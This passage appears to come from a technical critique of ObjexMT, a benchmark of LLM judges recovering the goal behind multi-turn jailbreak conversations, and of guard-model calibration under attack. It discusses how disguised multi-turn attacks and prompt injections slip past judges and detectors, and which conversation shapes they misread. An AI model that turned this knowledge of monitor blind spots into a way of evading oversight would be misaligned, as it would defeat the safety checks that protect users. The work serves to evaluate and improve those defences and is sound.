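The published margins of error are probably too narrow. Kimi K2's 95% interval runs from 0.594 to 0.630, a width that would be right if the 2,817 conversations were unrelated. But Ren and colleagues wrote three conversations for each HarmBench request in Attack600, and the 1,680 conversations in SafeMTData 1K come from 600 requests. If a model that recovers a goal from one conversation is more likely to recover it from another based on the same request, the benchmark provides less independent evidence than 2,817 unrelated conversations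 would.

### How far the marking inflates the scores

On the 300 labelled pairs, GPT-4.1 passed nearly every answer that the experts accepted, but about 18% of the answers it passed were ones they had rejected. If those pairs are typical, the measured accuracy can be corrected:

true accuracy = measured accuracy × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the wrong answers that passed, and dividing by recall adds back the right answers that failed. This gives 0.612 × 0.824 / 0.970, or about 0.52, for Kimi K2 and about 0.40 for Qwen3-235B. By the experts' standard, the best of the six models recovered the goal about half the time.

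The labelled pairs may not be typical. In an earlier version of the paper, two experts labelled only 100 pairs and the best cutoff was 0.61. The precision and recall in that version imply that 15 of the 61 answers the experts rejected still passed, or 25%. If wrong answers passed at that rate on every dataset, a judge that was always wrong would score 25%. But GPT-4.1 scored 16.7% on Attack600, so wrong answers probably passed less often there than in the sample. One correction is unlikely to fit all three datasets, and 0.52 is only a rough estimate for the benchmark as a whole.

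The cutoff is also uncertain because the sample was small. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the best cutoff ran from 0.45 to 0.90. This uncertainty seems to have had little effect on the comparison between models. When Kim and colleagues ignored the score and used GPT-4.1's categories directly, the accuracy of all three models in that version fell by about four percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 remained the most accurate.

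GPT-4.1 was both the marker and one of the six models being marked, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge could bias the scores. It came fifth, so any favouritism didn't put it near the top. As the marker, it saw only two sentences, so it couldn't repeat its own misreading of the conversation. But it might still have given higher scores to goals phrased in its own style, or treated a difference as minor when another model would call it major.

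The simplest check would be to add a second marker from another company, since attack success rates vary so much with the judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a way to avoid asking a model directly whether an attack worked. A model sees only the chatbot's reply and reconstructs the request that the reply seems to answer. The reply counts as a successful jailbreak only if this reconstruction wins most of its comparisons with alternatives. A similar method might work for ObjexMT without a similarity cutoff. The marker would decide whether a judge's answer is closer to the true goal than to the goals of other conversations.

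### Whether the messages reveal the goal

Better marking wouldn't help if the transcript fits several goals equally well, as the shortened party conversation did. Ren and colleagues designed the Attack600 conversations to look harmless and limited each to five user messages, so a judge's sensible answer can be marked wrong because it is broader than the original request or names a related goal.

The judges probably saw only the attacker's side as well. The instructions describe the transcript as a series of jailbreak prompts, and MHJ doesn't include the chatbots' replies. Kim and colleagues give the average transcript length as 828 characters, which is plausible for five short messages but not if replies were included. A judge reviewing a live conversation would also see the replies, which often make it clearer what the user is getting.

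Wording strongly affected how often chatbots recovered the task in an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who wrote three English versions of the same compressed requests. The first kept most of the ambiguity, the second made clear who was doing what, and the third turned the content into a natural request without adding new details. The share of replies that recovered the task was 15 to 41 percentage points higher with the third version than with the first for each of the six chatbots. When the chatbots received the harmful tasks as direct requests in English, they recovered at least 97%. The chatbots were responding to the requests, so a judge told to look for a hidden goal might do better on the ambiguous versions.

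But unclear conversations can't account for all the failures on Attack600. In the earlier version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 31.0% of the goals and GPT-4.1 only 16.7% from the same 600 conversations. Unless the marker favoured Claude's phrasing, GPT-4.1 missed at least 14% of the goals even though the conversations were clear enough to recover them.

A human score would give a better idea of the highest achievable score on this task, but Kim and colleagues don't report one. Their released data include every model's answer to every conversation, so comparing those answers is an easier check. If all the models give the same wrong goal, the messages probably point to it, and the reference label is doubtful. If their wrong answers differ, the conversation is either vague or hard, and a person would have to read it to tell which.

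Requiring a judge to state the goal in a single sentence causes some errors, since an attack can have several steps or more than one aim. Kim and colleagues suggest two alternatives for future versions. A judge could fill in separate fields for the action, the target and any constraints, which would show what part of the goal it missed. Or it could list several plausible goals with a confidence for each. The second option suits ambiguous conversations, because a judge could be right without having to choose one goal.

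### Longer conversations and the mix of datasets

One would expect a goal to be harder to recover when the attacker spreads it over more messages. Kim and colleagues write that accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points between conversations with one or two user messages and those with five or six. Their own table contradicts this:

| Model | 1–2 messages | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
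| Kimi K2 | 54% | 53% | 62% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 52% | 61% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51% | 50% | 61% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 42% | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 33% | 51% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42% | 33% | 49% | 80% |

Accuracy rises by 5 to 10 points for every model from the first column of the table to the third. It is lowest at three or four messages and increases most at seven or more. Kim and colleagues describe conversations of five or six turns as the most dangerous for judges and suggest having a person review confident verdicts on them. Based on the table, conversations with three or four messages need that review more.

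The paper attributes the jump at seven messages to attackers often restating the goal later on. That may be right, but the mix of datasets is a simpler explanation. Attack600 was built with a limit of five user messages per conversation, so it should have none longer than that, and SafeMTData 1K was made with the same method. MHJ has no such limit and averages 5.4 messages per conversation. Nearly every conversation with seven or more messages therefore probably comes from MHJ, where the models averaged 81% overall. Their average in the last column is 87%, so length itself may add a little or nothing.

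The results for transcript length have the same problem, and they also contain errors. Kim and colleagues divided the conversations into four equal groups by number of characters. Average accuracy rose from 33% in the shortest group to 40%, 68% and 81% in the others. They give the boundaries between groups as 1,500, 2,500 and 4,000 characters, which would make the median 2,500, but they report a median of 688. They also report a mean of 828, which is impossible if a quarter of the transcripts exceed 4,000 characters, because that quarter alone would bring the mean above 1,000. Each model's accuracies over the four groups average to its overall score, so the groups are probably real and the character counts wrong.

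The paper also puts the lowest error rate at 1,500 to 2,500 characters, although the group with that label has the second-lowest accuracy. It reports a slightly negative correlation between length and accuracy (−0.15), which is hard to reconcile with a rise in accuracy from 33% to 81%. Kim and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the mix of datasets and turn counts, and say that grouping by length removes much of this effect. It doesn't, because each group still has its own mix of datasets. The long groups could be more accurate simply because they contain more of MHJ.

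Comparing short and long conversations within each dataset would help settle the matter. Kim and colleagues propose a stronger test as future work, which would take one conversation and vary its length, the position of the revealing message and the amount of distracting material. The advice to distrust verdicts on very short transcripts is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't establish it.

### Every conversation was an attack

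ObjexMT doesn't test whether a judge would notice an attack, because the judge is told that the transcript is a jailbreak and asked for the harmful request behind it. The judge only has to decide which harmful goal fits, so it isn't penalized for assuming that every conversation has one. In real use, most conversations are innocent, and a judge that found a harmful goal in each of them would be useless.

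The earlier version of the benchmark included some harmless goals, in a fourth dataset called CoSafe. A model that followed the instructions and wrote a harmful goal would have got those wrong. The three models tested on that version recovered between 27% and 32% of CoSafe's goals. The later version leaves CoSafe out, which is why Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy rose from 0.515 to 0.603. Without CoSafe, its earlier score would have been about 0.63.

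Innocent conversations that look suspicious are the hardest controls. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses requests that seem harmful but have a harmless purpose, which the user may explain in later messages. A judge given one of these conversations and ObjexMT's instructions would have to invent a harmful goal.

Several other benchmarks from 2026 mix attacks with innocent conversations, but they require a label or a score rather than a stated goal. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to rate the intent of a whole conversation from 1 to 5. Its data include 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and a set of conversations on sensitive topics with no harmful aim. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses 14,038 conversations, of which 58.3% are safe. Some of the safe ones imitate the structure of an attack, with changing topics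 and gradually more complex questions.

The choice of control conversations can make a detector look better than it is. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* compared the MHJ attacks first with 183 machine-written conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, then with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The detector looked better against the machine-written conversations, which were less realistic and differed more from the attacks in length.

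Detecting attacks in the datasets ObjexMT draws on is also hard, at least for specialized detectors. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) built a roughly balanced test of 2,400 conversations from MHJ, SafeMTData and a third dataset. Its own detector reached an F1 of 0.704 when it read whole conversations, and Google's guard model ShieldGemma reached 0.258. Flagging every conversation in a balanced test would give an F1 of about 0.67. None of the detectors had trained on that multi-turn data, and a large general-purpose judge might do much better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge noticed the attack when it fails to state the goal.

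## Do judges know when they have misread the goal?

The six judges in ObjexMT were far too confident. Their confidence averaged about 0.87, but by the benchmark's marking they stated the right goal only 55% of the time. Their confidence still tended to be higher when they were right, so it was of some use for spotting mistakes. It is less clear whether it would help to spot them among conversations of similar difficulty.

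Kim and colleagues compared the confidence each judge stated with the marks for its answers. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Error rate at 0.90 or above | Error rate at 0.95 or above | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.612 | 0.259 | 0.292 | 29.4% | 23.6% | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.603 | 0.206 | 0.254 | 14.9% | 6.4% | 0.242 |
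| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.599 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 32.4% | 22.9% | 0.290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.542 | 0.362 | 0.356 | 41.4% | 31.1% | 0.287 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.490 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 37.2% | 30.3% | 0.373 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 47.7% | 39.7% | 0.472 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on every measure of confidence, and Qwen3 did worst. Qwen3 was wrong 39.7% of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 0.95, and 52.2% of the time when it reported at least 0.80.

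Kim and colleagues don't report how many answers passed each threshold. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate of 6.4% would be impressive if it applied to half the conversations, but of little use if it applied to 2%. The model was right on 60.3% of all conversations, so at most 64% of its answers can be in the group with that error rate. The released data include every confidence score, so anyone could count the answers that passed each threshold.

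### Too confident at every level

A judge's ECE is always at least as large as its average overconfidence. The two are equal in size only if the judge is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, gives the figures needed to check this for three of the judges. Its accuracies differ from those above because it included the CoSafe dataset and used a more lenient similarity cutoff.

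| Judge, first version | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.809 | 0.515 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.877 | 0.441 | 0.436 | 0.437 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.888 | 0.441 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

The last two columns are almost identical, so these judges were overconfident at nearly every confidence level they reported, including the lower ones.

The later version seems to follow the same pattern. Its mean confidence for each dataset implies that the six judges are overconfident by about 0.31 on average, which is close to their average ECE of 0.32. Adding a judge's ECE to its accuracy therefore gives a good estimate of its mean confidence, about 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 0.87 and 0.90 for the other five.

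Differences in accuracy explain most of the differences in ECE. Kim and colleagues observe that judges with a higher ECE tend to be less accurate. If five judges report nearly the same average confidence, the less accurate ones must have the higher ECE, regardless of how well they recognize their own mistakes. Only Claude Sonnet 4 departed from this pattern. It was slightly less accurate than Kimi K2 but had a lower ECE because it reported lower confidence.

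Results on ordinary questions also suggest that average confidence barely changes with difficulty. In Dai and Wang's tests, a closely related version of Qwen3-235B was right 79% of the time with an ECE of 0.13, so its mean confidence was at most about 0.92. On ObjexMT, Qwen3-235B's accuracy was 32 percentage points lower, but its mean confidence was still about 0.89.

The vagueness of some conversations would excuse a wrong answer but not high confidence in it, because a judge that recognized the vagueness could have reported a confidence of 0.2. Lenient marking doesn't explain the overconfidence either, because stricter marking would lower the judges' accuracy and widen the gap between their confidence and accuracy.

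### Worse than reporting the same number every time

All six judges would have had better (lower) Brier scores if they had reported their overall accuracy as their confidence for every conversation. Kim and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their accuracy and Brier figures. For Claude Sonnet 4, this constant forecast would have scored 0.239 (0.603 × 0.397), and the judge scored 0.254. Qwen3 scored 0.416, when its constant forecast would have scored 0.249.

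A judge would need labelled examples to know its own accuracy, which may make this baseline seem unfair. Always reporting 0.5 requires no examples and would score 0.25, which is also better than all six judges. Assuming a confidence of 0.5 every time would therefore have been more accurate than using the numbers the judges reported.

The confidence scores still contained some information about which answers were right. Lowering every confidence score by the judge's average overconfidence reduces its Brier score by the square of that amount. For Claude Sonnet 4, subtracting about 0.206 from every confidence score would reduce the Brier score from 0.254 to about 0.212, which is better than the constant forecast. The subtraction doesn't change the differences between the confidence scores, so the information must be in those differences.

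The same adjustment would bring all six judges below their constant forecasts, though Qwen3 only just, at about 0.242 against 0.249. These estimates use the same conversations to find the adjustment and to test it. The right amount to subtract would change on new conversations if the judges' accuracy were different.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

All six judges had an AURC below their error rate, so their confidence ranked their judgements better than chance. Raw AURC scores still favour the more accurate judges, though.

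One way to compare them is to ask how far each judge got from uninformative confidence towards a perfect ranking. According to *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, the best possible AURC for a judge with accuracy a is approximately (1 − a) + a ln a. The error rate is 1 − a, so the largest possible improvement is −a ln a, and the share that a judge achieved is:

share of possible gain = (error rate − AURC) / (−a ln a)

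A share of 0 means that confidence was uninformative, and 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns the identification of molecules, uses a similar relative AURC. Applying the formula to Kim and colleagues' figures gives:

| Judge | AURC if uninformative | Actual AURC | Best possible AURC | Share of possible gain |
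|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.458 | 0.287 | 0.126 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.397 | 0.242 | 0.092 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.510 | 0.373 | 0.160 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.401 | 0.290 | 0.094 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.388 | 0.293 | 0.087 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.172 | 0.15 |

Kimi K2 was the most accurate judge and the second best calibrated, but it comes fifth here. Gemini 2.5 Flash was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.362, but its confidence ranked its answers about as well as Claude Sonnet 4's did. Gemini was wrong more often than DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 and had a much higher ECE, yet its AURC was slightly lower than theirs. This is a counterexample to Kim and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the risk-coverage curves, that better calibration makes it safer to rely on a judge's confident answers.

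Gemini's error rates at the three confidence thresholds make its AURC of 0.287 look less secure. It was wrong on 45.8% of all conversations, 42.4% of those with confidence of 0.80 or above, 41.4% at 0.90 or above and 31.1% at 0.95 or above. All four rates are higher than its AURC, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. The average could be that low only if the error rate was much lower at some other level of coverage, most likely among the highest scores. Gemini may have been more accurate when it chose 0.98 or 1.0 over 0.95, or the calculation may have happened to place correct answers ahead of wrong ones with the same score.

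Claude Sonnet 4's result doesn't have this problem, because its good ranking shows in error rates that don't depend on the order of ties. Its error rate fell from 39.7% overall to 31.6%, 14.9% and 6.4% at the same three thresholds.

### Telling easy conversations from hard ones

The judges' confidence differed much less between datasets than their accuracy did. These figures are averages over all six judges:

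| Dataset | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack600 | 0.84 | 24.3% | 0.60 |
| SafeMTData 1K | 0.86 | 57.0% | 0.29 |
| MHJ | 0.92 | 80.9% | 0.11 |

Confidence rose by 0.08 between the hardest dataset and the easiest, while accuracy rose by 57 percentage points. The judges were closest to calibrated on MHJ, where they made the fewest mistakes. On Attack600, they were wrong about three times in four but still reported an average confidence of 0.84.

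Even so, confidence was highest on the easiest dataset and lowest on the hardest, and AURC uses confidence only to rank conversations. Suppose a judge had these average accuracies and reported a confidence of exactly 0.84 for every Attack600 conversation, 0.86 for every SafeMTData 1K conversation and 0.92 for every MHJ conversation. Its confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones within any dataset, but its AURC would be about 0.32, compared with 0.45 for uninformative confidence. Its share of the possible gain would be about 0.42, higher than that of four of the six real judges.

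The AURC figures therefore don't show that a judge can tell which of its answers are wrong within one kind of conversation. Some of the measured ability may just be recognising that MHJ conversations are easier, which would help little if attackers used only the harder kind.

There is evidence that Claude Sonnet 4's confidence did more than separate the datasets. In the first version of the paper, its lowest error rate on any dataset was 13.5%, on MHJ. If its confidence had depended only on the dataset, no threshold could have brought the error rate much below that. But in the later version, its error rate was 6.4% when its confidence was 0.95 or above, so those answers must have been unusually reliable even for an easy dataset.

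GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 fail this test. In the first version, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 16.6% of MHJ conversations. In the later version, it was wrong on 30.3% of the answers across the benchmark that it gave with a confidence of 0.95 or above. The figures for Qwen3 are 26.7% and 39.7%. Accepting every answer these judges gave on MHJ would have produced a lower error rate than accepting only their most confident answers across the benchmark.

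A better test would be to calculate type-2 AUROC separately within each dataset. The released data contain everything this requires.

### Tied confidence scores

Models tend to state only a few different confidence values, so many answers in ObjexMT probably share the same one. Kim and colleagues sort the answers by confidence to calculate AURC but don't say how they order ties. If their code left tied answers in the order of the data file, and the file listed one dataset after another, the AURC could be far from what a random order would give.

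As an extreme case, suppose a judge with the average accuracies above reports a confidence of 0.95 for every conversation. Its expected AURC is about 0.45 if the conversations are in random order. If the file lists MHJ first and Attack600 last, its AURC is about 0.32, and if that order is reversed, it is about 0.60. The six judges each reported more than one confidence value, so the effect on them would be smaller, but it could still change their ranking.

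Similar problems have affected other work. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that existing AURC code treated each tied case as a separate step, which added considerable noise. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five sources of confidence using a related measure. Agreement between repeated answers ranked first when they drew straight lines between the few available thresholds, but last when they counted only thresholds an operator could choose.

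*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging over all random orders within each group of ties. Recalculating ObjexMT's AURC this way would show whether Gemini really matched Claude Sonnet 4. Until then, we can conclude little from the small differences between judges in the share of possible gain. The large gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 is more credible because their error rates at the three thresholds also differ greatly.

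### The same judges on a different mix of conversations

Two of the three judges tested did much worse in the first version of the benchmark than in the later one. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on 36.4% of the answers it gave with confidence of 0.90 or above in the first version, and on 14.9% in the later one. At 0.95 or above, the rates were 21.3% and 6.4%. Claude's share of the possible gain in AURC rose from 0.23 to 0.51 between versions, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.17 to 0.39. Qwen3's hardly changed, at 0.17 and 0.15.

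This is most likely because CoSafe was later removed. It had made up about a third of the conversations, and all three judges did poorly on it. The different similarity cutoff can't explain the change, because the first version used the more lenient cutoff, which should have produced fewer errors.

The judges seem to have been as confident on CoSafe as on the other datasets. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence was 0.809 with CoSafe included, and its accuracy and ECE in the later version imply that it was about the same without CoSafe. Mean confidence for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 also changed by less than 0.01. If the judges had reported much lower confidence on CoSafe, removing it would have raised their averages.

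These averages also suggest that a judge would invent a harmful goal for CoSafe's harmless conversations and have little doubt about it, which matters for anyone monitoring ordinary traffic. The later figures describe how well confidence works when a conversation is already known to be an attack.

### What one prompt and one pass can show

The judges had to report a confidence, but the instructions didn't define it or specify how close an answer had to be to the reference label to count as correct. A judge might have reported its confidence that it had identified the general kind of goal the attacker had, which is easier to get right than the exact goal.

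The judges could also have been predicting how similar their answer would be to the reference label, which would explain part of the gap. In the first version, the average similarity was 0.600 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.551 for GPT-4.1 and 0.552 for Qwen3. The judges' mean confidence exceeded these averages by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.34 respectively, so they were overconfident even on this reading.

Rewording the request for confidence might not much change how answers rank by confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings on 100 questions with GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model, and the confidence scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable across wordings, though less so for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

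But two sets of scores can be highly correlated even if one is much higher than the other. In Hsiao's tests, a warning about past overconfidence greatly reduced calibration error for some models. The same warning might have reduced the judges' ECE on ObjexMT, so the published figures describe these judges only with this prompt. The ranking results are probably less sensitive to the prompt's wording, although nobody has tested that on disguised conversations.

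There is also some evidence that models have trouble assigning low confidence to a plausible mistake, whatever its source. Kim and Kang gave five small open models answers to ordinary questions and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. The models' confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones taken from another model. A judge that misreads a jailbreak often makes this kind of mistake by stating a harmful goal that fits the topic but isn't the attacker's.

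A single pass also can't show how much a judge's answers vary. In the later version, Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable words, and they acknowledge that this probably understates the uncertainty in practical use. A judge might report one goal with a confidence of 0.9 even if it would have given three different goals in five attempts. Repeating the task would show whether disagreement between a judge's own answers predicts its mistakes better than its stated confidence does.

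Judges newer than these 2025 models may do better, though results on ordinary questions are mixed. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 was almost exactly as accurate as Qwen3-235B but had a better type-2 AUROC (0.88 versus 0.82) and a better ECE (0.08 versus 0.13). Gemini 3.1 Pro, also newer and almost as accurate, did worse than Qwen3-235B on both measures (0.79 and 0.15).

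## What attacks and long conversations do to confidence

ObjexMT's judges were almost as confident on its hardest dataset as on its easiest, though they were much less accurate. Other studies help explain how this can happen. The text may be unlike anything in the judge's training data, or it may lack a fact without the judge detecting the gap. A phrase typical of safe or unsafe text may determine the verdict regardless of the rest. A model that takes part in a long exchange may also become more certain of its position, or switch to a new one and be just as certain of that.

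Many of these studies measure only accuracy, which can show that judges get worse but not that they become overconfident. A judge whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% might also lower its confidence to 60%, which would warn its operator that its judgements had become less reliable.

### Guard models on attacked prompts

Liu and colleagues measured confidence directly in nine guard models, all now old, on 12 sets of prompts and replies. Six of the models can label user prompts, and the table gives their expected calibration error (ECE) on plain harmful requests from HarmBench and on HarmBench requests altered by jailbreak methods.

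| Guard model | ECE, plain requests | ECE, attacked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% |

Calibration was much worse on the attacked requests for three models, about the same for Llama Guard, and somewhat better for the two Aegis models. The two sets contain different requests, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.

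WildGuard labelled the attacked prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%. If both published figures are right, most of that calibration error came from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of its labels were wrong. Within any bin, confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the bin's error rate, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. At least 21.5 points must therefore come from bins where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. Underconfidence wastes reviewers' time but is less dangerous than confident mistakes.

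The Llama Guard figures are clearer evidence of overconfidence. A yes/no judge that picks the more probable label never has a confidence below 50%, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 50%. Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 had ECEs of 69.3% and 59.6%, so they must have made many confident mistakes.

The guard models were better calibrated on chatbots' replies to the attacks, with ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks distort prompts more than replies. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the reply. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each group contained only 33 to 69 replies.

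### Two attempts at recalibration

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the confidence scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 moves every confidence score towards 50% without changing the verdicts. They chose the constant using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording.

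Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The operator gives the guard model a blank prompt, records the probability of each label, and divides each label's later probabilities by its recorded value. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. Suppose it gives a real prompt 99% for "safe" and 1% for "unsafe". Dividing by 0.995 and 0.005 gives 0.995 and 2, which rescale to 33% and 67%, so the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

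The next table shows ECE before and after each method on the attacked prompts. The last two columns cover OpenAI Moderation, a collection where 69% of prompts are harmless.

| Guard model | "Safe" on a blank prompt | Attacked, original | Attacked, temperature | Attacked, contextual | OpenAI set, original | OpenAI set, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% | 9.0% | 14.8% |
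| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% | 13.7% | 39.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% | 13.9% | 28.3% |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% | 30.2% | 15.6% |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 58.7% |

Temperature scaling barely helped on attacked prompts. It had a larger effect on replies, cutting Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8% but raising the ECE of another guard model, MD-Judge, from 12.9% to 17.2%.

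Contextual calibration lowered the ECE of five of the six models on the attacked set, and Liu and colleagues call it impressively effective for prompts. Those five lean towards "safe" on a blank prompt, so the method pushes them towards "unsafe". Aegis Defensive leans the other way, and its ECE rose. The attacked prompts all come from harmful requests, so any push towards "unsafe" looks like better calibration there. On the mostly harmless OpenAI set, ECE rose for the five models and fell for Aegis Defensive. The method seems to have shifted the verdicts towards one label more than it made the scores reflect doubt. An operator who doesn't know how common attacks are can't tell whether that shift will help.

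### Newer guard models

More recent guard models are better calibrated on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest current guard models at ranking unsafe text, and 8.8% for the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It converts the difference into a probability of harm, rather than predicting a label. LLaDA-Guard also made fewer mistakes with a confidence above 90% than Qwen3Guard or WildGuard did. The benchmarks cover single prompts and replies, so it's unclear whether LLaDA-Guard would keep its advantage in an attack spread over many messages.

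Training a guard model to treat rewordings of a text alike also improves its calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that this reduced ECE by 35% to 40% for Llama Guard models on a set of chatbot replies, though the larger version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23%.

A low ECE can hide the most important mistakes. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads, such as an email. Biswas fixed each detector's cutoff using a standard set of direct attacks and harmless prompts, then tried other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was harmless stayed between 99% and 100%. The cutoff may explain part of this confidence, because missed attacks always score below it. If the cutoff is very low,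 the detector will be highly confident that every attack it misses is harmless.

Another of Biswas's results doesn't depend on the cutoff. One detector had a good-looking ECE of 6.2% on a mix of 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks, but 90.7% on the attacks alone. The overall ECE was low because most of the documents were harmless, and the detector scored those correctly and confidently. The same would happen with a judge of conversations. If it labels 10 attacks in 10,000 conversations as harmless with a confidence of 1.0, those errors add at most 0.1 percentage points to its ECE.

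Confidence can fall on unfamiliar text. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a confidence threshold set to accept 80% of its verdicts on development data. On three new benchmarks, only 34% to 42% of its verdicts passed. The drop in confidence would have given an operator some warning, but also far more verdicts to review than planned.

### Judges near chance when attack, chatbot and topic change

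*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest test of how unfamiliar replies affect judges, but it measures only accuracy. Its 6,642 human labels cover four chatbots, five ways of attacking them and 100 harmful requests. The four judges' accuracy depended on the combination of chatbot and attack. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of Gemma-27B's. A judge that does well on one chatbot may therefore do badly on another, even when the attack is the same. Accuracy also varied by topic, but even on the 41 requests that the judges handled best, it averaged only 70%.

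Changing the cutoff didn't help. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, the AUROC of the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. This AUROC is the chance that a harmful reply gets a higher harm score than a harmless one. It differs from the type-2 AUROC, but it still matters for confidence. If a judge's scores carry no information about harm and half the replies are harmful, its verdicts will be right half the time at every score, and no adjustment could make a confidence calculated from those scores useful. The audit doesn't show whether the judges were confident in their mistakes.

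The judges also tended to be wrong about the same replies. When three judges were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

The audit covers only replies that another judge had already flagged, so it is a good guide to contested cases but doesn't reliably indicate a judge's overall error rate.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* found that, across 12 chatbots, its classifier's agreement with rechecked labels fell sharply as the share of successful attacks rose (correlation −0.96). The classifier's average confidence followed that agreement only weakly. Agreement was lowest on replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, and 31.1% of those replies were incoherent. The chatbots also differed in size and in how the researchers ran them, so the attacks may not have caused the drop in agreement.

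### Information that the judge doesn't know is missing

A judge may correctly read everything it is given and still be wrong because it lacks information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three models decided whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document and between 0.565 and 0.587 without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 was much stronger than the other two models, but that didn't make up for the missing document. These figures measure only accuracy, not confidence.

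*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models recognize such a gap. It gave AI systems eligibility cases that were missing one to four critical facts, and the right response was to say that the case couldn't yet be decided. Almost all the systems gave that response less than 35% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave it 70% of the time when four facts were missing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 7% of the time when only one was missing. Sonnet also ruled the person ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact.

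A model might rule while estimating a 50% chance that it is right, so its willingness to rule doesn't measure its confidence. But the results suggest that a small gap is easier to overlook than a large one, and a well-disguised conversation has only small gaps. Without the requests about the calendar and the errand, the surprise-party conversation reads like a complete plan for a dinner. An operator can create the same problem by cutting a long conversation to fit a length limit, or by showing the judge only the latest reply.

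### Surface cues

Refusal phrases are a useful cue in ordinary replies. In the collection that Wan and colleagues used, a program that only searched for them missed 7 of the 48 harmful replies and wrongly counted 27 others as harmful. The cue fails when a reply opens with an apology and then complies.

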